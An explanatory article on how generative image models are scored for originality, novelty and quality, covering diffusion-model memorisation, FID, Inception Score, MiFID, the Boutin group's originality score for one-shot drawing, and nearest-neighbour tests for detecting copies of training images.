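# Originality and recognizability scores for generative models

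## Copying, originality and why one score is not enough

A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of items, such as photographs or drawings, and then produces new items of the same sort, called samples. Samples are hard to judge because a model can produce excellent-looking images by storing its training images and reproducing them. Researchers use two scores, originality and recognizability, to detect this. Originality is the distance between a sample and an image the model has already received. Recognizability is the share of samples that a classifier, a network that sorts images into categories, assigns to the category the model was supposed to draw. Victor Boutin, Thomas Serre and colleagues developed the two scores between 2022 and 2024, on small models that draw a new character or object from one example.

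Researchers have measured originality from two different reference points. Boutin's group measures distance from the exemplar, the single example that the model has to vary, while most work on copying measures distance from the training set. The two measures can give opposite results. If a model that never trained on giraffes traces a drawing of a giraffe line for line, the tracing is at distance zero from the exemplar but may be far from every drawing in the training set. Here, originality means distance from the exemplar, and novelty means distance from the training data.

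### How a diffusion model learns and samples

Much of the recent evidence on copying comes from diffusion models, which make images by removing noise a little at a time. Training starts by spoiling real images. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, write the spoiling step as

$$X_t = \alpha_t X_0 + \sigma_t Z$$

Here $X_0$ is a clean image, $Z$ is Gaussian noise (drawn independently for each pixel from a bell curve), and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. At $t=0$ the weights are $\alpha=1$ and $\sigma=0$, so the image is intact. At $t=1$ they are $\alpha=0$ and $\sigma=1$, so only noise remains.

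The network receives a noisy image and predicts the clean one. Its training loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the original, averaged over the training images, noise levels and random draws of noise. Many implementations have the network predict the noise instead, which is nearly equivalent because subtracting the noise and rescaling recovers the image.

Sampling runs the other way. The sampler starts from pure noise, feeds it to the network, uses the guess to step to a slightly cleaner image, and repeats until no noise is left. Write $\bar{x}(t, x_t)$ for the network's guess at the clean image. The direction of each step depends on

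$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = \frac{\alpha_t\,\bar{x}(t,x_t) - x_t}{\sigma_t^2}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability density of noisy images at level $t$. The left-hand side is the direction in which the current noisy image would most quickly become more probable. The literature calls it the score function, an unlucky clash with "score" in the sense of a mark out of ten.

### Why the perfect optimiser copies

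Take a fixed training set of $N$ images $x^1,\dots,x^N$ and ask which guess makes the loss as small as it can be. For squared error the best guess is an average over all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy input, each weighted by how probable it is as the source. A finite training set offers only $N$ candidates, so Buchanan and colleagues can write the answer down exactly:

$$\bar{x}_{\text{mem}}(t,x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x^i\,\frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}, \qquad w_i = -\frac{\|\alpha_t x^i - x_t\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

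A toy case illustrates the formula. Suppose each image is a single pixel, the training set contains only the values −1 and +1, and $\alpha_t=1$, so there is no fading. The noisy input is 0.2. With heavy noise ($\sigma=1$), the weights are about 60% for +1 and 40% for −1, and the guess is 0.2. With light noise ($\sigma=0.2$), the weight on +1 exceeds 99.99%, and the guess is +1. The same happens with real images in many more dimensions. Early in sampling, the best guess is a blur of the whole dataset. As the noise falls, one training image takes nearly all the weight, and the sampler produces that image.

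Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, put the same fact in terms of probability: the loss has its minimum at a mixture of Gaussians, one cloud of probability centred on each training point. The clouds shrink onto the points as the noise goes to zero. They also stress how odd this is next to ordinary supervised learning, where a network can fit every training label perfectly and still do well on new cases. A diffusion model has no such happy case, because one that fits its training objective perfectly can only copy. Whatever is new in the output of a real diffusion model exists because training stopped short of the optimum, or because the network could not represent it. (Marion and Wu put most of the weight on training time, which has to grow with the dataset before copying sets in.)

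Real models can copy their training images when the dataset is small. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained a small diffusion model on 100 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images, and drew 500 samples. Of these, 483 were copies, which together reproduced 96 of the 100 photographs. When they trained on 2,000 or more photographs for the same number of steps, they found no copies, though for the larger sets they compared the samples with only 2,000 of the training images.

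### Novelty, fidelity and the two ways to fail

A generative model memorises when it produces copies or near-copies of training items. Marion and Wu distinguish novelty from fidelity, which people often conflate under the word "generalization". Novelty is the absence of memorisation. Fidelity is the quality of the samples and how accurately they match the true data distribution, including its proportions. For example, a model trained on cats and dogs that draws perfect cats but no dogs has poor fidelity.

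Their argument for measuring novelty and fidelity separately uses two imaginary models. The first outputs pure noise, which is useless but perfectly novel because it resembles nothing in the training set. The second outputs copies of its training images, which look as good as real images but have no novelty. A novelty score alone would rank the first model above every useful one, and a fidelity score alone may well favor the second.

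A single score might be able to penalize both faults, and several researchers have built one for this purpose. But the scores the field uses are not built that way.

### What FID and Inception Score compute

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, one passes a set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception, a network with prior training in classifying photographs, and keeps a list of 2,048 numbers from one of its last layers for each image. The list works as a position in a feature space, where distance stands for dissimilarity, and each set of images becomes a cloud of points. FID reduces each cloud to its centre $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the cloud spreads in each direction and how the spreads go together. With $r$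 for real and $g$ for generated, it is

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows as the centres move apart, and the second is zero when the two spreads match. A lower distance is better. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, still describe this family of distances as the de facto standard for images, video and audio.

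FID compares the overall feature distributions of real and generated images, so it does not detect when a generated image has exactly the same features as a real one. Heusel and colleagues also used the training images as the real set, so a model that reproduced its training set in the right proportions would get an almost perfect score.

The Inception Score is a year older and comes from *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016). It uses the same kind of classifier but keeps the labels. For each sample $x$ the classifier gives a probability to every label $y$, written $p(y|x)$, and averaging over all samples gives $p(y)$. The score is

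$$\text{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary a lot from image to image. Real images play no part in it at all, which Heusel and colleagues counted as its main drawback. They also worked out its ceiling. A set of $m$ samples can score at most $m$, and it gets there when every sample belongs to a different class and the classifier is certain each time. With a classifier that knows a thousand classes, a model that had stored one clear photograph of each could earn the maximum of 1,000.

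In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) trained a GAN on CIFAR-10, then scored the training set itself as though it were a model's output. A GAN (generative adversarial network) includes a generator that learns by trying to fool a second network that looks for fakes. The training set scored better than the GAN on both Inception Score (11.3 against 6.49) and FID (0.51 against 38.6). When FID was computed against test images that no model had trained on, the training set's score rose only to 5.63, and the GAN's stayed at 38.6. On a second dataset, ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, they found that a model would need to memorise 32 training images to beat a well-trained GAN on Inception Score, and 1,024 to beat it on FID.

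That GAN is old, and current models reach far lower FIDs, so a small store of copies would no longer beat them so easily. Held-out images still barely help, though, because training and test images come from the same distribution and the two sets as a whole lie close together. As Marion and Wu point out, anything near one set is therefore near the other.

*On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) reports that sample images printed in other papers included photographs of cars from the CIFAR-10 training set. The models that produced these copies had impressive Inception Scores and FIDs. The cars appeared several times in the training data with slight variations. The researchers noticed the copies by luck, so they could not tell how many others there were.

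FID rises when a model copies a few images too often. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) reports an experiment in which a diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10 with some images repeated many times. Of its 50,000 samples, 16,605 were copies, and its FID was 26.46, against 3.90 for a control model. Without the copies, the FID was 4.70. The score was high because a third of the output went to a few images. A model that copied its whole training set evenly would not have this imbalance for FID to detect.

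Some researchers now distrust FID when a model could be copying. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) treats it as a secondary metric for models with only 4,096 training images, because reproducing the reference images can improve the score. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) chose its models for generating embryo images using both FID and a separate check for copies.

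A low FID doesn't guarantee good individual pictures either. Lee and Kim describe how Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, changes as it is set to follow its text prompts more closely. Its individual pictures score higher on a network that predicts human preferences, but its FID on a standard set of photographs gets steadily worse.

### Single numbers that punish copying

In 2019 the competition site Kaggle hosted a contest to generate pictures of dogs, with 20,579 real ones to learn from. Bai, Raffel and Lin (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, describe how they designed it. They expected entrants to cheat by memorising, so they ranked the 924 teams by a modified distance:

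$$\text{MiFID} = m_\tau \cdot \text{FID}$$

The multiplier $m_\tau$ is 1 for most entries. When the average distance from the generated images to their nearest training images falls below a threshold $\tau$, the multiplier becomes one divided by that average distance (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). As expected, some entrants cheated, either by submitting the training images outright or by building GANs solely to memorise them. The penalty separated most cheats from honest entries, but it misclassified a few, and the organisers still had to read the code of the top 1,000 submissions.

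MiFID makes blatant copying a losing strategy, but its single score combines copying with poor image quality. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and a set of near-copies has an FID of 2 and an average distance of 0.1. Its MiFID is 20, the same as that of a mediocre model with an FID of 20 and no near-copies. The score alone is not enough to tell which model needs more training and which needs less. The choice of penalty also fixes in advance how much image quality a given amount of copying is worth. *Transport Novelty Distance* (2025) also proposes a single distance for quality and novelty, for models that generate materials. In its toy demonstration, the distance catches a memorising model "with well-tuned parameters".

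Gulrajani and colleagues trained a new critic, a network that scores samples, to tell a model's output from real test images, and used its success as the measure of distance. If a model repeats a limited set of images, a large enough critic can memorize them and spot the fakes, so copying worsens the score without anyone having to define a copy. On CIFAR-10 the GAN scored 12.97 and the copied training set 14.62, where lower is better, so not every one-number score favours copying. But the two other generative models in the test, neither of them a copy, scored 16.17 and 18.11, worse than the copied set. The GAN may also have had an advantage, since its training resembles the critic's. Using two scores avoids these trade-offs but no longer gives a single ranking.

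### Drawing from one example

The scores of Boutin and colleagues come from one-shot generation, a setting where FID and the Inception Score have further problems. In this task, a model receives one exemplar of a category that was absent from its training and has to produce new members of that category. People do this easily. Someone shown an unfamiliar letter can write a slightly different version that others will still read as the same letter.

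*Diversity vs. Recognizability* (Boutin, Singhal and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons the usual scores fail here. First, there are few samples per category. A common dataset has 20 drawings of each character, and 20 points can vary in at most 19 directions, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix over 2,048 dimensions. Second, the test categories are new, and Inception, which was trained on familiar photographs, may not produce meaningful features for them. Training a replacement on the drawings does not solve the problem. When the researchers trained a standard classifier on 18 drawings per character, its error on the remaining two rose while its training error fell, a common sign that a network is memorizing its examples.

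The noise-versus-copy argument also applies when the exemplar replaces the training set. A model that redraws the exemplar exactly gets the maximum score for recognizability and zero for originality, while one that varies it too freely produces drawings that are original but no longer recognizable as members of the category.

Omniglot contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Boutin and colleagues hold out three characters per alphabet (150 in total) for testing, so a model has seen every alphabet but not every character. One weakness of Omniglot as a measure of human originality is that its contributors saw an exemplar and were instructed to reproduce it as accurately as they could.

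In *Diffusion Models as Artists*, Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023) built a second dataset, QuickDraw-FS, from the online game *Quick, Draw!*, in which players have under 20 seconds to draw a given word. The game had collected over 50 million drawings in 345 categories, but one word can cover several shapes. "Clock", for example, includes both round dials and digital displays, and no single exemplar could represent both. The researchers therefore sorted each word's drawings into six clusters by visual similarity, using features from a network trained on drawings from the game. They discarded clusters that had fewer than 500 drawings, were too loose, or were too close to another cluster, and removed two more by eye. This left 665 visual concepts with 500 drawings each, split into 550 concepts for training and 115 for testing.

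The drawings in QuickDraw-FS vary more than those in Omniglot. On a normalised measure of spread within a category, QuickDraw-FS averages 0.48 against Omniglot's 0.37, and its most varied category reaches 1.10 against 0.66. The players never saw the exemplars, so the human "variations" on an exemplar are drawings made in response to a word.

In both datasets the exemplar is the drawing nearest the middle of its class. With $f(x_i)$ for the position of drawing $i$ in the feature space and $N$ drawings in the class, the exemplar is drawing number

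$$i^* = \arg\min_i \left\| f(x_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x_k) \right\|_2$$

Boutin and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that one could also pick the exemplar at random. Picking a central one ensures that the exemplar is typical, which matters for any score that measures distance from it. If the exemplar were unusual, an ordinary drawing of the same thing would count as highly original.

### Conditioning and guidance

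The simplest way the 2023 paper gives a diffusion model the exemplar $y$ is to stack it with the noisy image $x_t$, like an extra colour channel. The network learns to predict the noise from both. Sampling then follows the conditional score function, $\nabla \log p(x_t|y)$, which points towards images that are probable given the exemplar. Another model in the study first compresses the exemplar into a short list of numbers and uses these to adjust the network's internal layers.

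Guidance strengthens the exemplar's pull. The same network also learns to remove noise with a blank in place of the exemplar, which gives an unconditional score function, $\nabla \log p(x_t)$, pointing towards drawings in general. The sampler combines the two:

$$\nabla \log p_\gamma(x_t|y) = (1+\gamma)\,\nabla \log p(x_t|y) - \gamma\,\nabla \log p(x_t)$$

The number $\gamma$ is the guidance scale. At $\gamma=0$ the second term vanishes and the sampler follows the exemplar-conditioned network unchanged. For larger values, the right-hand side is easier to understand as the conditional score plus $\gamma$ times the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores. If the conditional score at some pixel is 0.5 and the unconditional score is 0.3, then $\gamma=1$ gives 0.7 and $\gamma=2$ gives 0.9. Guidance exaggerates only what is particular to the exemplar, because the two scores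 should agree on features common to all drawings, such as background colour or stroke thickness, and where they agree the difference is zero.

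## The originality score and its distance from the exemplar

Boutin and colleagues introduced the originality score in 2023. To compute it, they run the exemplar and the sample through the same trained network, which turns each image into a list of numbers, and take the straight-line distance between the two lists. With $e$ for the exemplar, $v$ for the sample and $f$ for the network, the originality of $v$ is

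$$c(v) = \left\| f(v) - f(e) \right\|_2$$

The right-hand side is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two lists. An exact copy of the exemplar scores zero, and the score has no maximum. The formula doesn't use the training set, whereas the novelty check in *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) compares each sample with its nearest neighbour among 1.28 million training images.

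Comparing pixels directly, without the network, works badly for line drawings. If a sample repeats the exemplar exactly but sits three pixels further to the right, the thin strokes no longer overlap, and nearly every inked pixel counts as a difference. A good feature space puts the two drawings close together. For QuickDraw-FS, whose images have 48 × 48 = 2,304 pixels, the network reduces each drawing to 256 numbers.

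### How SimCLR learns its features

The network gets its features from SimCLR, a training method that needs no labels. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, start with a batch of $N$ images and make two randomly altered copies of each, for example by cropping. These copies are called views, and there are $2N$ of them. The network turns each view into a list of numbers $z$. Training pulls together the lists that come from the same image and pushes apart the lists that come from different images. For two views $i$ and $j$ of one image, the loss is

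$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\right)}$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The sum runs over all the other views in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ is a fixed number that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

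In a batch of two images, each view has one partner, and the loss pushes it away from the two views of the other image. With $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is about 0.34 if the view's similarity is 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of the other two views. If all three similarities are 0.1, the network cannot distinguish the partner from the other views, and the loss is about 1.10.

Boutin's group trained with batches of 128 drawings, which gives each view one partner and 254 others. Chen and colleagues went up to 16,382 others and found that larger batches helped, but they used photographs, which vary in many more ways than 48-pixel sketches. Small batches seem to have been enough for drawings. When Boutin and colleagues plotted the features of Omniglot's test characters in two dimensions in 2022, drawings of the same character clustered together, although the network was trained without labels.

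The choice of layer also matters. Chen and colleagues discard the last few layers after training because the features just before them work better for other tasks. *Understand and Improve Contrastive Learning Methods for Visual Representation* (2021) reports the conjecture that the loss causes this by removing information from the layers closest to it. In Boutin's network, the loss acts on the 128 numbers from the final layer, while the originality score uses the 256 numbers from the layer before it.

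### Which changes the features tend to ignore

*An Empirical Study on Improving SimCLR's Nonlinear Projection Head* (2024) describes the aim of SimCLR as features that stay the same under a wide range of transformations. Which transformations these are depends on how the views are made, and that is a choice. Chen and colleagues used cropping, colour distortion and blur. Boutin and colleagues chose randomly among three alterations that suit black-and-white drawings:

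- a crop covering between 10% and 90% of the image, resized to full size;
- a combination of rotation by up to 15 degrees, a shift of up to 5 pixels, a zoom between 0.75 and 1.25, and a slant of up to 10 degrees;
- a perspective distortion, as though the paper were tilted away from the viewer.

A model that returns the exemplar tilted by 10 degrees and slightly enlarged should therefore get a low originality score. This is desirable because the sample is otherwise a copy. The score will probably not be exactly zero, since the loss only requires two views of a drawing to be more alike than views of different drawings.

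Mirror images are not on the list, so the training does not push the features of a mirrored drawing towards those of the original. A model that merely flipped its exemplar could therefore get a fairly high originality score. The wide range of crops may cause the opposite error. Training the network to match a view of one corner of a drawing with a view of most of it makes its features less sensitive to missing parts, so a sample that leaves out half of the exemplar could be scored as closer to it than a person would expect. Nobody has measured either effect for this score.

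When Chen and colleagues used only random crops to create the views, the network could match the views almost perfectly, yet its features were poor. Their explanation is that two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, so the network could match them by colour and learn little about shape. Adding colour distortion removed this shortcut.

### Originality and diversity

In 2022, before they had the originality score, Boutin and colleagues used diversity, which gives one number to a whole class. For $N$ samples $v_1, \dots, v_N$ of class $j$, it is

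$$m = \frac{f(v_1) + \dots + f(v_N)}{N}, \qquad \sigma_j = \left(\frac{\sum_i \| f(v_i) - m \|^2}{N-1}\right)^{1/2}$$

This is the standard deviation of the samples around their own average $m$, and the exemplar does not appear in the formula. The formula divides by $N-1$ instead of $N$ to correct for the small number of samples, 20 per character in Omniglot.

In an example with two features instead of 256, the exemplar is at (0, 0) and three samples are at (0.3, 0.4), (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, −0.5). Their originalities, measured from the exemplar, are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.3, with a mean of 0.93. Their diversity, measured from their own average at (0.70, 0.23), is 0.81.

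Suppose another model draws the same thing three times, and all three samples land at (0.6, 0.8). Each has an originality of 1.0, so the mean is also 1.0. Mean originality alone would rank this model above the one with three different drawings, even though its diversity is zero. Diversity, in turn, doesn't measure distance from the exemplar. If we move the first model's three samples 5 units to the right, far from the exemplar, the diversity is still 0.81, while the mean originality rises to 5.73.

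The two quantities are linked by an identity that holds for any set of samples:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left\| f(v_i) - f(e) \right\|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left\| f(v_i) - m \right\|^2 + \left\| m - f(e) \right\|^2$$

The average squared originality is the spread of the samples around their centre plus the squared distance from that centre to the exemplar. For the three different drawings this is 0.98 = 0.44 + 0.54. For the three identical ones it is 1 = 0 + 1. A high average can therefore come from samples that vary or from samples that all differ from the exemplar in the same way, and the average alone does not distinguish these cases.

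The main text of the 2023 paper swaps the descriptions of the two scores. It describes diversity as the mean distance to the exemplar and originality as the mean distance to the centre of the class. The formulas in Appendix P match each score with the correct distance.

The same appendix plots each category's average distance to the centre against its average distance to the exemplar. The points lie close to a straight line for people and for every model (the lowest $R^2$, the share of variation that the line accounts for, is 0.86). The slopes differ:

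| Source of the drawings | Slope |
|---|---|
| People | 0.67 |
| Diffusion model with guidance | 0.61 |
| Diffusion model without guidance | 0.58 |
| Few-shot diffusion model | 0.43 |

The few-shot diffusion model compresses the exemplar into a short list of numbers before using it. If the exemplar were at the centre of every cloud of samples, the two distances would be equal and the slope would be 1. Boutin and colleagues conclude that the exemplar is slightly off-centre.

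The human slope of 0.67 is not surprising, even though the exemplar is the drawing nearest the centre. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost no point lies near the middle of a cloud, and two points picked at random usually lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre. By Pythagoras, the distance between them is then about 1.41 times the distance from either one to the centre, which gives a ratio of 0.71, close to the human slope. The few-shot model's slope of 0.43 is harder to explain this way. Its drawings may tend to move together when they move away from the exemplar, as the three identical samples do. This is only suggestive, though, because a slope is not the same as a ratio.

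### How much the choice of network matters

Boutin and colleagues chose SimCLR and Euclidean distance partly for convenience. SimCLR is easy to train because it needs no labels, and they call Euclidean distance the more natural of the two distances they tried. To test whether these choices mattered, they replaced SimCLR with a Prototypical Net, which learns from labels to place images of the same category close together and is also their classifier for recognizability. They also replaced Euclidean distance with a cosine distance, $\sqrt{2-2C}$, where $C$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists. This equals the Euclidean distance between the lists after each is scaled to length one, so it depends only on their directions. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (6, 8) are at cosine distance zero and Euclidean distance 9.

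They then compared the resulting scores by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores give the same ordering and about 0 when the orderings are unrelated. The 2022 paper did the same for diversity, using the 150 test characters of Omniglot. As an alternative to the standard deviation, it summed the cosine distances between all pairs of samples in a class.

| Score | What changed | What stayed the same | Rank correlation |
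|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | Euclidean or cosine | Prototypical Net | 0.97 |
| Originality | Euclidean or cosine | SimCLR | 0.85 |
| Originality | SimCLR or Prototypical Net | Cosine | 0.66 |
| Originality | SimCLR or Prototypical Net | Euclidean | 0.62 |
| Diversity | SimCLR or Prototypical Net | Standard deviation | 0.85 |
| Diversity | SimCLR or Prototypical Net | Pairwise cosine | 0.71 |
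| Diversity | Standard deviation or pairwise cosine | Prototypical Net | 0.73 |
| Diversity | Standard deviation or pairwise cosine | SimCLR | 0.63 |
| Diversity | Moderate or strong alterations in training | SimCLR | 0.90 |
| Diversity | Moderate or light alterations in training | SimCLR | 0.79 |

Boutin and colleagues take these figures as evidence that both scores are robust. All the correlations are positive and statistically significant, but significance here only rules out the possibility that the scores are unrelated, which nobody would have expected. The size of the correlation is more informative. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.97 means that two methods agree on which of two items scores higher about 93 times in 100. At 0.62 they agree about 72 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

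Originality depends quite a lot on the choice of network but hardly at all on the choice of distance. I expect some disagreement between networks, because the Prototypical Net learns to shrink differences within a category, which are the differences originality is supposed to measure. I would trust the large gaps in originality between models, but a small gap could change sign with a different network.

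For diversity, the measure of spread matters about as much as the network. The last two rows show that the strength of the alterations has a smaller effect. The light setting rotates drawings by at most 7 degrees and the strong one by up to 30. The group ran this check only on diversity, so how much originality depends on the alterations is an open question.

Measuring spread by comparing pairs is still in use. *One-step Diffusion Models with $f$-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) studies models that generate images from text, where there is no exemplar and hence no originality to compute. It reports the average cosine similarity between all pairs of images in a batch, using features from DINO, another network trained without labels. The paper rejects an existing diversity score because it rose when the guidance scale was increased, which is known to make a model's images less varied.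 This is a better check than a correlation between two networks, because the right answer is known in advance. Originality passes a version of this check, since it fell as guidance rose in the 2023 experiments.

### Units and rescaling

A raw distance in a feature space has no natural unit. It depends on the size of the images, the number of features in the network and how large their values are. When building QuickDraw-FS, Boutin and colleagues treated a cluster as too loose above 1,800 and two clusters as too close together below 700. These cut-offs are meaningful only for the network they used.

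They therefore rescale each image's list of features so that its entries have a standard deviation of one. Suppose a network with three features gives (2, 4, 6) for one drawing and (20, 40, 60) for another. The standard deviations are 1.63 and 16.3, and dividing by them turns both lists into (1.22, 2.45, 3.67), so the distance between the lists falls from 67 to zero. This normalisation discards the overall strength of the network's response and keeps its pattern.

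To check whether normalising changes which models look diverse, the paper computes each model's diversity with and without it. The two versions have a rank correlation of 0.99. The paper describes normalising for diversity, but its published originality scores run from about 0.25 to 1.15, so they are evidently normalised too. Normalising puts scores from different datasets on a similar scale, but a network trained on handwritten characters and one trained on sketches of objects can still respond to different changes.

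Rescaling the scores also makes them depend on which other models are in the comparison. To compare models with people, the 2022 paper converts each score to a z-score by subtracting the average over all the models and people in the comparison, then dividing by the standard deviation over the same group. *Latent Representation Matters* (Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues, 2024) takes each model's average originality and rescales it to run from 0 to 1 across all the models tested.

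Suppose three models have raw originalities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and people have 0.7. After rescaling, the models score 0, 0.5 and 1, and people score 0.75. Now add a fourth model with a raw originality of 1.2. The second model drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and people drop from 0.75 to 0.375. The gap between them halves, so the second model looks closer to people on this axis, although the drawings from both are unchanged.

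This rescaling matters because readers of the 2024 paper are meant to judge a model by its distance from the human point, not by how original it is. These distances can be compared within one plot, where the same rescaling applies to every model, but not between plots or papers. One extreme model can also make all the others look more human. Measuring originality in units of the human average would avoid the problem.

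### What the distance leaves out

The originality score measures how far a sample is from the exemplar, but not in which direction. In the two-feature example, samples at (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) both have an originality of 1.0, though one could be a good variation on the exemplar and the other a scribble. Similarly, adding a short tail to the letter O makes it a Q, while stretching it into a tall oval leaves it an O, and a reader can't tell from the distance which change altered the letter. The 2023 paper links higher originality to more inventiveness and creativity in the model, but it acknowledges that the score doesn't measure whether a sample still represents the concept.

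The average also doesn't show how much the samples differ from one another. According to the 2024 paper, originality measures how "diffuse" a model's samples are, but three identical drawings at (0.6, 0.8) are not diffuse at all and have a mean originality of 1.0.

It is also unclear whether people would see a large distance as a large change. Boutin and colleagues show drawings sorted by originality and find the order similar to human judgement, but they base this on looking at a figure and did not ask people to rate the drawings. The 2022 paper makes the same observation about diversity. There the least diverse characters had a few simple strokes and the most diverse had many, so the score partly measures how complicated the character is.

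Two images can have very similar features and still differ in ways that anyone would notice. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) shows this for CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with captions. The researchers generated images whose CLIP features were as close as possible to those of a chosen photograph. Every generated image was closer to its target than the nearest real photograph was. Yet one of them lacked a rocking chair that was among the main objects in the original, and a picture of a grey fox looked plainly unreal. The test is harsh because the images came from a deliberate search for matching features, and it used CLIP rather than SimCLR.

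Boutin and colleagues accept that their networks may not match human perception. In 2024 they argued that the comparison stays fair because the same networks score people and models. That argument works if the networks misjudge both in the same way, but they might not. The SimCLR network learned from human drawings, and a diffusion model can leave marks that no person makes, such as broken strokes or specks of noise. If the network reacts strongly to these defects, they raise the model's originality score.

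QuickDraw-FS also limits how original people's drawings can be on this score, but it places no such limit on the models. Its clusters were sorted using SimCLR features, the same kind of features used to measure originality, so a person's drawing that lay far from a cluster's centre was likely to end up in another cluster or in none. Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering probably reduces the variety of the human drawings.

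## Novelty measured against the training data

A sample can be far from its exemplar and still copy a training drawing. In a one-shot test, training excludes the exemplar's category but includes similar ones, and the model may have memorised drawings from them. Suppose the exemplar is at (0, 0) in a two-feature space, and the training set contains a drawing of a similar object at (0.6, 0.8). A model that reproduces this drawing gets an originality of 1.0. If the two objects look enough alike, a classifier may also assign the drawing to the exemplar's category, so both scores would be good. Neither score uses the drawing's distance to the training set, which is zero.

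Such copies are possible with both datasets. Omniglot's test characters come from the same alphabets as characters in the training set. Boutin and colleagues split the QuickDraw-FS concepts at random, and some words supplied several concepts, so one kind of clock may well be in the training set and another in the test set.

One could determine whether a model copies its training data by finding the most similar training drawing for each sample. Nobody seems to have published this check for models trained on QuickDraw-FS or Omniglot. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) describes an older evaluation in which people tried to tell a model's drawings from human ones. With an ideal model, they would be right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. A model that copied its training drawings would also do well on this test, because people made those drawings.

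### Nearest neighbours and the ratio test

The simplest measure of novelty is the distance from a sample $x$ to its nearest neighbour in the training set $T$:

$$d(x) = \min_{t \in T} \|x - t\|_2$$

It is hard to choose a distance below which a generated image counts as a copy. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), found that no single cut-off on pixel distance works for CIFAR-10. One generated image was only 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it was about equally close to many others because they all contained blue sky. Another generated image was a copy although its nearest training image was fairly far away in absolute terms, and close only in comparison with the rest of the training set.

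They therefore divided the nearest distance by a typical one. Hasegawa and Yasuda, in *Quantifying the Ease of Reproducing Training Data in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2025), write the calibrated distance between a sample $\hat{x}$ and a training image $x$ as

$$\ell(\hat{x}, x) = \frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|_2}{\alpha \cdot \text{mean}_{y \in S}\,\|\hat{x} - y\|_2}$$

where $S$ contains the $n$ training images nearest to the sample and $\alpha$ is a number the user has to tune. With this measure, Carlini and colleagues searched about a million images from 16 diffusion models and identified 1,280 memorised photographs. The models had mostly memorised the same ones, so which photographs get copied seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model.

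Much recent work uses a simpler version with only two neighbours. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) defines the ratio of the nearest to the second-nearest distance, and the memorised fraction of $M$ samples as the percentage whose ratio is below a third:

$$r(x) = \frac{\|x - x_{(1)}\|_2}{\|x - x_{(2)}\|_2}, \qquad f_{\text{mem}} = \frac{100}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\!\left[r(x_i) < \tfrac{1}{3}\right]$$

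A third is the usual cut-off, but it is only a convention. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) counts a sample as memorised when its nearest neighbour is at least 1.5 times closer than the next, which puts the cut-off at two thirds. Here are four invented samples under both rules:

| Sample | Nearest | Second-nearest | Ratio | Copy at 1/3? | Copy at 2/3? |
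|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact copy | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| Loose copy | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| New picture of a blue sky | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.91 | No | No |
| Copy of a photograph that is in the training set twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | No | No |

The weakness in the last row matters because CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates, and models are especially prone to copy duplicated images. The two copies in the training set are equally close to the sample, so the ratio is 1 however closely the sample matches them. Averaging over more neighbours helps. If the ten nearest images include the two duplicates at 0.5 and eight others at 5.0, their mean distance is 4.1, about eight times the distance to the source. Removing duplicates before running the test would also work.

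The size of the training set also affects whether an image counts as a copy. Suppose a loose copy is 1.0 from its source. In a set of 1,000 photographs, the next nearest might be 4.0 away, which gives a ratio of 0.25, and the image counts as a copy. In a set of a million, some unrelated photograph may well be within 2.0, which raises the ratio to at least 0.5, and the same image no longer counts as a copy. With a fixed cut-off on distance, a larger set has the opposite effect, because a new image is more likely to have a close neighbour by chance and be counted as a copy.

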